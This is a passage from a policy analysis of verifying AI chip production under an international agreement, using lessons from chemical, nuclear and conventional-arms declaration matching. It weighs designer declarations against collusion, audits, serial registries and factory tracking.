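Reporting thresholds cause discrepancies between two countries' declarations even when both countries use the same threshold. In one of the OPCW's examples, each country makes a company report only if that company's own trade reaches the treaty threshold. The exporting country's total leaves out its smaller traders, so it declares 1.2 tonnes while the importing country declares 2.6. Every company has followed its national law, but the treaty requires each country to add up all its trade before applying the threshold.

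The OPCW has tried several remedies. In 2008 its member states adopted guidelines on declaring imports and exports, which the WTO describes as a way to reduce mismatches. The OPCW also writes to the countries concerned and asks them to choose a cause for the mismatch from a standard list. For some causes, a country's reply also authorises the OPCW to correct its declaration. These measures had little effect on the mismatch rate between 2019 and 2023. When officials from 128 member states met in The Hague in November 2024, the agenda included best practices for resolving mismatches (OPCW, 2025).

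Some differences remain after the follow-up. A country that checks its records and finds no error can choose "not identified", which confirms its original figure. In another of the OPCW's examples, a correction reduces a gap from 35 tonnes to 15. The OPCW then stops treating it as a mismatch because it is below the 30-tonne threshold, although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

The OPCW's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 describe following up with countries about mismatches but do not mention any violation discovered this way. This is weak evidence that none was found, because much of the correspondence is confidential. If seven out of ten large transfers fail to match for innocent reasons, a mismatch caused by a violation would also be very hard to identify.

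Reports of Schedule 1 transfers match much better. Both countries notify the OPCW of each transfer and also include it in their annual declarations. Their reports matched for nine of the ten transfers in 2022 and 28 of the 29 in 2023, and in both exceptions only the receiving country had reported. There are far fewer of these transfers, which makes them easier to check, but having a separate notice for each one, rather than only an annual total, must also help.

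### Nuclear material

The sender and receiver of a shipment of nuclear material can disagree about how much it contained, or their reports can fail to match for clerical reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles these as separate problems.

The shipper–receiver difference is the quantity the sender states for a batch minus the quantity the receiver measures. It is rarely zero, because no instrument measures nuclear material perfectly. Analysts compare the difference with the combined uncertainty of the two measurements to judge whether it is significant.

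Suppose the sender and receiver of a batch of plutonium both measure it, with standard deviations (a measure of typical error) of 30 and 40 grams respectively. If their errors are independent, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²), or 50 grams. A difference of 60 grams is then only 1.2 standard deviations and could easily be chance, but a difference of 200 grams is four standard deviations and would need explaining. Analysts commonly set the limit for an unexplained difference at two or three standard deviations.

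Differences too small to matter individually can add up. If 25 such shipments each arrive 40 grams short, each difference is less than one standard deviation (50 grams), but the total shortfall is 1,000 grams. The standard deviation of the total is 50 × √25, or 250 grams, so the shortfall is four standard deviations. Either theft or a badly calibrated instrument that makes the same error every time could explain it.

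The IAEA uses the term "transit matching" for finding a report of receipt for each reported shipment. Nardi's 1986 article in the IAEA's bulletin, *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, describes how this worked for transfers between countries. Software paired two reports only if they met strict criteria, including identical batch names. Staff then tried to match the rest by hand.

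| Year of shipment | Records | Matched by software | Matched by hand | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 |

The IAEA eventually matched 98% to 99% of the records from 1982 to 1984. Many of the unmatched records from 1985 lacked only the receiver's report, which could arrive up to two months after the goods. The IAEA's result is far better than the OPCW's for most chemicals, but it took a lot of manual work because receivers often did not know the sender's batch name or replaced it with their own.

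By 2016 the IAEA was receiving reports of about 500,000 transfers a year, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). Its software could match about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries, roughly the same as in 1984 and 1985. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) proposed linking batch names to the identification numbers on the containers.

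Every three months the IAEA sends importing countries a list of shipments that other countries say they sent, and twice a year it sends exporting countries a list of their unconfirmed shipments. Some cases have still stayed open for years or even decades, which Gilligan and colleagues say countries should not accept. Countries with nuclear weapons make many of their reports voluntarily, so one side may report a transfer that the other has chosen to leave out. Records can also differ when a ship breaks down and returns to port after its cargo has been recorded as an export.

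To make matching easier, Gilligan and colleagues recommend that the receiver first report the sender's batch name and quantity, and submit corrections afterwards. This is sensible for linking records, but the first match shows only that the receiver copied the sender's figures correctly. Inspectors can learn whether the quantities agree only from the receiver's own measurement.

Nardi reports that the unmatched records from 1982 to September 1985 covered much less than a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Neither Nardi nor Gilligan and colleagues describe a violation that matching exposed, although the IAEA uses the results in its investigations. Matching cannot reveal a shipment that neither side reports. Iran, for example, imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it, and acknowledged this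 to the IAEA only in 2003.

### Conventional weapons

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly established in 1991, is a voluntary arrangement rather than a treaty. Each year, governments report how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they exported and imported, and which country was on the other side of each transfer. The UN publishes the reports, so outsiders can compare exporters' reports with importers'. *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), calls the two-sided reporting a "built-in verification mechanism" but acknowledges that not all transfers match.

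Chalmers and Greene (1997), in *Developing the UN Register*, compared exporters' and importers' reports of transfers in 1996. Exporters listed 152 transfers, but 56 could not be compared because the importing country had not taken part. Of the other 96, only 40 (42%) matched. In *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, Chalmers and Greene (1999) put the rate for 1997 at about 40% again and saw no significant improvement since the Register began. The United States, the largest exporter, did worse than other significant exporters, with 18% of its reported exports matching in 1996 and 24% in 1997.

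Later figures are less complete. For 2012, exporters reported 760 battle tanks and importers only 446, according to IPS's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014). That gap includes tanks sold to countries that filed no report, so it doesn't measure how often exporters' and importers' reports matched. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2019) found that by 2019 participation had fallen to all-time lows, especially among importers, and the quality of the reports had hardly improved.

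Chalmers and Greene blame the mismatches on bureaucratic mistakes, long shipping times, and disagreement about weapon categories and when a transfer takes place. Some mismatches were easy to correct. South Africa reported exporting two Impala aircraft to Cameroon, which reported receiving six. South Africa checked, found its mistake and sent the UN a correction. Others were stranger. Hungary reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus, which had never reported exporting anything to Hungary. Turkmenistan reported exporting 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft to Russia, which reported receiving none of them. Chalmers and Greene suspect that Turkmenistan had listed its own armed forces' equipment in the wrong place.

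A mismatch could not prove a violation of the Register, because reporting is voluntary and the Register does not limit how many weapons a country may buy. Chalmers and Greene thought the discrepancies were rarely meant to mislead. They were more suspicious of perfect agreement. Iran's reports had always exactly matched those its suppliers had already filed, and China was a prominent supplier. China stopped reporting in 1998, and by the following March Iran had not reported either.

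### What would be easier and harder with chips

A chip company has better records of what it buys than a trade ministry has of its country's trade. The ministry has to combine reports from many traders, and it loses no money if its total is wrong. If TSMC billed Nvidia for 10,000 wafers and delivered 9,000, Nvidia would notice long before anyone filled in a declaration. Both companies keep the order, invoice and delivery record, so they could usually settle an honest disagreement in days. A foundry also has more power over its customers than an arms exporter has over a foreign government that declines to report, particularly if the agreement forbids the foundry to start production without a declaration number.

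Reports based on invoices have the same weakness as the copied figures in nuclear reports. If Nvidia copies the quantities it received from TSMC's invoices, a match shows only that both companies have the same invoice. Nvidia's report would be useful only if Nvidia counted the goods that arrived and reported that number.

Chips are also easier to count than chemicals or plutonium are to measure. Inspectors can tell whether a box contains 100 packages or 99 without a statistical test, so they would have no good reason to copy the OPCW's tolerance for differences. Morgan Stanley estimated in May that Nvidia has 875,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. At 14 accelerators to a wafer, a 1% tolerance would let more than 120,000 accelerators go unexplained.

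The number of records should be manageable. A million logic wafers a year, about three times what Epoch AI's estimates imply for the four largest designers in 2025, would fill 40,000 lots of 25. If each lot changed hands four times, there would be 160,000 transfers to match, about a third of the number reported to the IAEA in 2016. The IAEA's difficulty with batch names is a reason to require the foundry's lot and mask numbers on both forms from the start.

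Chips are harder to match than shipments of solvent because they change form between the two reports. A foundry reports wafers, whereas the designer may report finished packages, so inspectors have to convert one into the other with the reconciliation formula. The nearest equivalent in the chemical treaty is a mixture that one country reports whole and the other reports by ingredient. In the OPCW's example, 58 tonnes of such a mixture produce three mismatches even though both countries report the quantities correctly.

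It can also be unclear when a chip has been delivered, or to whom. If dies go straight from TSMC to Amkor, TSMC might report a delivery to Nvidia on the day they leave, while Nvidia reports a receipt on the day Amkor accepts them. With a custom chip, TSMC might name Broadcom as the recipient while Google also expects the same chips. Participants in the UN Register could not agree on when a tank had been transferred, and chips add a complication because, unlike most tanks, they can belong to one company while another is still building them. An agreement could define the time of delivery as when a shipment is scanned on arrival at the packaging house.

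The IAEA's experience suggests that the biggest difficulty could be matching reports across a national border. Its software did far better with transfers within a country, where both sides report through the same national authority, but most AI chips are made outside the designer's country. If the two governments passed on only annual totals, inspectors would have little more information than the OPCW has for Schedule 3 chemicals. Both companies would also need to use the same form and codes.

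Taiwan is not a UN member, so the UN did not ask it to report to the arms register. But the United States listed its exports to Taiwan in a footnote to its own report. In protest, China stopped taking part. Chalmers and Greene thought the register worked better with China in it than with the Taiwan figures, and advised exporters to omit those figures if they had to choose. An AI agreement could not omit Taiwan, because that would leave out TSMC. If Beijing refused to accept a declaration from Taiwan's government, as it might, TSMC, Alchip and MediaTek would have to report directly to the international inspectors.

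## Which kinds of cheating a second declaration would expose

Most mismatches between declarations under the older treaties probably came from honest mistakes. A company that meant to deceive inspectors would try to submit figures that matched. Designer declarations would therefore work best against a company that lied without help from its supplier or customer, and worst against companies that one government could order to lie together.

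| Violation | Would designer declarations expose it? | What would contradict what |
|---|---|---|
| A factory hides output while the designer reports honestly | Yes, for chips the designer received; no, for extra chips made for someone else | The designer's receipts exceed the factory's declared deliveries |
| A designer hides receipts while the factory reports honestly | Yes, but the factory has already given the true number | The factory's deliveries exceed the designer's receipts |
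| Both lie consistently on one government's orders | No | Nothing in the two reports |
| A front company declares the true quantity but a false customer or purpose | Only if inspectors can check the supposed customer | The customer's receipts fall short of the front company's deliveries |
| A designer declares an accelerator as another kind of chip | Rarely without a test | A sampled chip outperforms its description, or the designer buys memory that the declared product does not need |
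| The designer and manufacturer are one firm or closely tied | Rarely | Only figures from outside suppliers or customers |

### When one company lies alone

Suppose the foundry in the earlier reconciliation example finishes 10,000 wafers but declares only 9,000. At the same yields, the hidden 1,000 wafers would make about 21,000 accelerators. If the designer declares all 10,000 wafers, inspectors would see the discrepancy. If only manufacturers made declarations, inspectors would have fewer figures to check against the foundry's. Where the foundry also does the packaging, the only other manufacturer with relevant figures is the memory maker.

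However, a foundry has little reason to hide chips that its customer will report. It would do better to run extra wafers with the designer's masks and send them to a secret buyer. The designer would not have ordered or paid for those wafers, so its honest declaration would match the foundry's false one. The foundry could also record working dies as failures and keep them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a rule that would help with false claims of scrap. It counts broken AI chips as working until the treaty's technical body has arranged for someone to certify their destruction. If an agreement extended this rule to dies, a foundry that claimed a poor yield would have to present the bad dies.

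When a designer hides chips it has received, inspectors already have the true number from the factory. Requiring a declaration from the designer still has some value, because it would then have to make a false statement to hide them. With no duty to report, it could hide 5,000 chips without telling inspectors anything untrue.

A designer that cheated carefully would know what the factory had reported, so it would admit receiving the chips and lie about what happened next, as Sophgo could have done. Inspectors would then have to count its stock or check its claimed deliveries. The draft treaty would help them check deliveries by requiring governments to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could search it for the chips the designer said it had delivered.

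### When the quantity is true

If a front company declares the right number of chips but names a false customer, its figures will still match the factory's. Phytium could have hidden military buyers this way. Inspectors would need evidence from further along the supply chain to detect the lie.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how exporters could find such evidence before a sale, using an enhanced know-your-customer check that searches corporate filings and other public records for hidden owners. They rate this check as moderately effective, and it does not show what a customer does with the chips later. Under current US rules, Nvidia is not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips unless it knew that the distributor meant to divert them. Nvidia is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, but it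 has no general duty to track every chip.

An agreement could give sellers a stronger reason to care where their chips go. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each advanced chip. If someone diverts a chip, the latest holder in the record is held responsible. If the agreement also required buyers to confirm receipt, a front company that invented a buyer would remain responsible for the chips. It could still escape responsibility by selling them to a shell company that confirmed receipt and then dissolved.

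If a designer declares an accelerator as some other kind of chip, inspectors might not count it at all. Scher and colleagues say it is difficult to tell what a chip does from its outward characteristics, although high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuits for multiplying matrices distinguish current AI chips. Memory makers' reports would expose a designer that bought hundreds of thousands of HBM stacks for a product that supposedly used none, but not one whose accelerator used ordinary memory.

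Foundries might recognise a designer's false description of a chip. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says foundries have significant visibility into chip designs, but the US government found that they cannot reliably judge performance. Part of the disagreement may be about what contracts currently allow foundries to examine. Either way, a false description would be useful mainly because inspectors could test it. If a laboratory measured ten times the arithmetic speed given on the form, inspectors would have strong evidence of deception.

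### When the companies answer to one government

Two companies under the same government's orders could agree on their figures before submitting them. If a foundry and a designer both left out the same 1,000 wafers, comparing their declarations would show no discrepancy. Inspectors would need evidence from someone outside the arrangement, or would have to count the goods themselves.

How independent companies are depends on who is checking them. Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix have different owners and are based in three different places, so American officials might consider matching reports from them very good evidence. Chinese officials might not, because the US government already uses export rules to influence where all three send their products.

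Washington would have the same worry about Huawei and SMIC, which are separate companies but both Chinese. Foreign memory makers could once have provided an outside check. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. No Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume, so it is unclear where the memory came from.

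Huawei may also be moving into memory manufacturing. It was reportedly working with the Chinese government and the memory maker SwaySure on a plant in Shenzhen that would make DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is built from (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). Amir (2026), in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?*, relays a broader claim that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 chip factories behind state-owned fronts, but Huawei denies that this network exists.

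If the claim is true, SwaySure's report on memory would be no more independent of Huawei than SMIC's report on logic dies. Inspectors also could not compare figures from factories that nobody had declared. Another declaration from Huawei would add very little, but records of equipment deliveries might reveal an undeclared factory, and examining an Ascend processor might show who made its memory.

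### How much independence is worth

Suppose inspection detects a violation with probability 0.5, and an independent designer's report detects it with probability 0.4. Both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so adding the report raises the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.7. Collusion would quickly reduce this gain.

If the designer colludes with the factory in half of all violations, its report is useless in those cases. The chance of detection is then 0.5 when they collude and 0.7 when they don't, or 0.6 on average. If the designer always colludes, the chance falls to 0.5, the same as with inspection alone.

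Matching reports could do harm if they make inspectors less careful. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical case in which inspectors relax once they have a second set of figures, so their own chance of detection drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

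| How often the designer colludes | Detection if inspection stays at 0.5 | Detection if inspection drops to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Half the time | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the right-hand column, the second declaration lowers the overall chance of detection if the designer colludes in more than about 58% of violations. An agreement that adopts designer declarations should therefore not cut inspections in exchange.

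The two methods can also overlap without any collusion. The total would stay at 0.5 if the designer's report exposed only violations that inspectors would have found anyway, and would rise to 0.9 if it exposed only violations they would have missed. Designer declarations would therefore be most useful for things that inspectors rarely see, such as dies that a designer keeps in private warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that combining independent methods raises the chance of detecting hidden data centres.

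These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for chip declarations. The 0.4 must include only cases where inspectors recognise the violation, not those where they dismiss the mismatch as a yield or timing error.

### Other ways to close the gaps

An agreement could use several other measures instead of designer declarations, or alongside them.

| Measure | Where it would help most | Main weakness |
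|---|---|---|
| Foundries collect designers' data | Identifying the company behind an order | Nobody else's figures can contradict the foundry's count |
| Audit rights over designers' books | False stocks and invented buyers | The designer can prepare its story after it learns of the audit |
| HBM and packaging reports | Hidden output and some misdescribed accelerators | They may not name the end customer |
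| Serial-number registry | Chips diverted after registration | It misses chips that never receive a number |
| Teardown of sampled chips | Misdescribed chips and unexpected dies | It does not show how many chips exist |
| Protected whistleblowers | Companies that lie together | Nobody can count on someone coming forward |

Extending the US foundry due diligence rule to every designer would cost little and give inspectors many of the names they need, but not a second count to compare with the foundry's.

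Audit rights would let inspectors examine a designer's orders, stock records and payments without requiring routine forms. This would reveal fewer trade secrets. The main problem is that a designer that has filed nothing can find out what inspectors know and then produce a history that fits. Sealed quarterly forms would remove much of this advantage, because designers would have to defend the stock figures they had already filed.

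Governments may also be reluctant to use such rights. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries request short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, which cannot refuse, but no country has ever done so. Inspectors would therefore do better to audit designers at random than to wait for a government to make an accusation.

A manufacturer-only declaration system would already include reports from memory makers and packaging houses, so designer declarations have to improve on that system. Those reports are quite good at exposing hidden production. If each package has eight HBM stacks, the hidden 1,000 wafers would need about 180,000 stacks, which the memory makers would have shipped without any declared dies to match. A designer's report would strengthen the case and make it easier to investigate, but inspectors might have noticed the mismatch without it.

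A registry of serial numbers would help more after the chips leave the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes registering each advanced chip at manufacture and recording its owners, transfers and declared use. Inspectors could then ask to see particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an agency pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. They rate this method highly effective.

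If a company has secretly sold 10% of its registered chips and officials ask for 30 at random, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 has been sold. If the company has sold only 1%, the chance is about 26%. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a frontier training run needs a lot of chips. That is reasonable for large diversions, but catching small ones would require asking for many more chips.

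Serial numbers are also easier to copy than chips. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, described by Avellar and Grunewald, dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and verify the chips' identities using their built-in cryptographic keys. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware that shows signs of tampering is a realistic goal against such adversaries, but tamper-proof hardware is not.

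A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the response, which limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it would not help inspectors find finished chips in a warehouse.

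The US Congress is considering this kind of tracking in the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Lawmakers may add the bill to the annual defence package. In early December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including in that package a set of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

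The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among location checks, audits and other methods. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so a company could have time to move chips before inspectors arrived. The bill also covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so Chinese inspectors would learn nothing from it about chips that stayed in the United States.

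Taking apart a few chips would be a very efficient way to catch misdescribed products. Every die from the same mask set has the same layout, so one chip can reveal a lot about a whole production run. Inspectors would still have to test several finished products, because a designer can switch off circuits or change the memory. They would also have to choose the samples themselves, or the designer could hand over a weaker chip.

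Whistleblowers could expose violations even when every company's figures matched. Scher suggests modelling rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter for employees in countries that might treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason.

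A designer declaration could make whistleblowing more likely because more people would have to take part in a lie. Suppose twenty employees at a factory know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%, rising to about 33% if another twenty at the designer also know. Scher proposes that several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, sign statements that their organisation is not doing prohibited research. Designers could similarly have purchasing, warehouse and finance staff sign their chip declarations.

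### Whether tracking from the factory is enough

The strongest argument against designer declarations is that physical tracking would make them unnecessary. International inspectors would work in every factory that makes advanced logic chips or HBM and in every plant that packages them. They would count the wafers, seal the carriers, count again at the packaging plant and follow each chip to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few such plants exist, governments can halt production wherever tracking fails, and nobody can currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret.

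If such tracking worked, a designer would gain no chips by lying in its declaration. Inspectors would count extra wafers as they came off the production line. A front company could invent a customer, but the draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and approval before each transfer, and inspectors could watch the chips arrive. SMIC and Huawei could not hide output by agreeing on a false number, because inspectors would have their own count. Designers would also keep their order books private.

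The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for this kind of access. Inspectors could monitor certain former missile factories for thirteen years, and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

Inspectors in a chip factory would need to know which wafers to follow. Most of TSMC's advanced wafers are for phones and other processors. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that an agreement would have to specify which chips to track. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting factories to confirm that they make only authorised designs, but someone would first have to submit those designs and explain what they are.

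AI chips are easy to recognise by their memory, but packaging plants add that memory weeks after the wafer is made, possibly in another country. Inspectors could follow every advanced wafer until then, at great cost, or ask the designer what the dies will become.

Inspectors would also need to know whom the chips were for. Avellar and Grunewald observe that inspectors can confirm that a site has the right chips only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Similarly, an inspector who watched a sealed carrier leave TSMC could not tell whether it was going to the right place without knowing who had ordered the wafers and where they were supposed to go.

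These are good reasons to get some information from designers, but they do not justify the whole quarterly form. A designer could register each mask set once, before production, and state what the chip is and whom it is for. Inspectors could check that description against the foundry's layout and a tested sample, and each recipient could confirm what arrived. If inspectors could follow every relevant wafer, a designer's allocations and quarterly receipts would add little.

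Complete tracking is a demanding requirement, though. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. China would have to let foreign inspectors into SMIC, and Taiwan would have to let inspectors Beijing trusted into TSMC. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the IAEA's agreement with Taiwan and the United States, which allows the agency to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Until inspectors had such access, they would have to rely more on declarations, including those from companies that might be colluding.

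Tracking would also have to be almost perfect. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that two separate groups of 16 H100s, with about $1.6 million of hardware, could exceed the draft treaty's training limit within about two years. A single wafer can yield enough working dies for both groups. If a carrier of 25 wafers went missing between two plants, inspectors could ask the designer whether it had received the dies, but could rely on the answer only if the designer had no part in the theft.
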